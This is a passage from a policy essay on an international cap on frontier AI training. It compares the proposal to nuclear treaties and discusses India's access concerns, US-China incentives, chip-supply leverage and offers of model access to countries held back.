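India has put more weight on access. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governing AI also meant making it available to everyone, especially in poorer countries that lack computing power, skilled people, data and money. China and India both signed that summit's statement on inclusive AI, while the United States and Britain did not. India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. The first, held in Britain in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit.

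India rejected two nuclear treaties that it considered discriminatory, and it would have a similar complaint about a training cap that let American companies keep models India could not legally match, though it has not said that it would refuse one. Its case might be stronger this time, because a country can forgo nuclear weapons without giving up a technology that its schools, hospitals and businesses want.

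The British position has changed since Paris. Burnham's proposed pact is based on the principle that humans must always control AI, which almost any government could accept. Few governments have said how large a training run they would allow, so it is hard to predict from their statements how they would vote on a specific limit.

### Whether Washington and Beijing would hold others back

The superpowers wanted a test ban in 1963 partly to hinder new nuclear states, and the United States and China could have a similar interest in a cap on AI training. If fewer countries could train frontier models, the two would have fewer developers to watch and less to fear from criminals or smaller states using a dangerous model. The draft treaty would also give them a special position, since American and Chinese inspectors would jointly approve the larger runs it still allowed.

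So far, though, the US and Chinese governments have focused more on each other than on third countries. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline that the White House set up with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is useful for avoiding misunderstandings, but it doesn't limit what third countries do.

They also compete for customers and influence in the countries they would be restraining. Chinese companies gain users abroad by giving away model weights, while American companies sell access to their models. If both governments agreed to stop companies from publishing powerful weights, China would give up more. Parekh describes the American industry as divided too, with Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on opposite sides over China and open models. Parekh also points out that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, while capability thresholds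 would not.

Some third countries could also block a cap. The United States and China could agree on a limit by themselves, but they would need help from Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, to keep track of new chips. In 1963 the countries without nuclear weapons had no comparable leverage over the superpowers.

### Compensation for those held back

A country that gives up large training runs mostly loses the chance to make its own frontier model. The leading countries could offer it access to theirs. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than a large training run, and a limit on training would free some of the leaders' chips to run models for others. Five percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site, equals about 74,000 H100s, nearly the capacity of Huawei's whole site at Horinger.

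However, any government considering the offer would realise that a supplier can cut off access. De Gaulle refused American nuclear technology partly because he did not want to depend on the United States. India did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though the treaty promised its members help with peaceful nuclear technology.

Leaders could reduce this dependence by handing over the weights of some models, but they could not take the weights back if the models turned out to be dangerous. They could more safely supply data centres with the slow connections that Scher and Thiergart suggested, which would make large training runs impractical. The host country would control the building and could keep its models running during a dispute. It would still need the leaders for better models, and for new chips when the old ones wore out.

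An offer like this might satisfy a country that mainly wants better medicine, schools and software. It would do little for China, which already has capable models and wants to be at least equal to the United States. The obvious offer to China is more chips. Salib thinks Washington should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal, and such a threat is more useful if Washington is also willing to lift it. Amodei's plan would keep the export controls, which leaves the United States with much less to trade.
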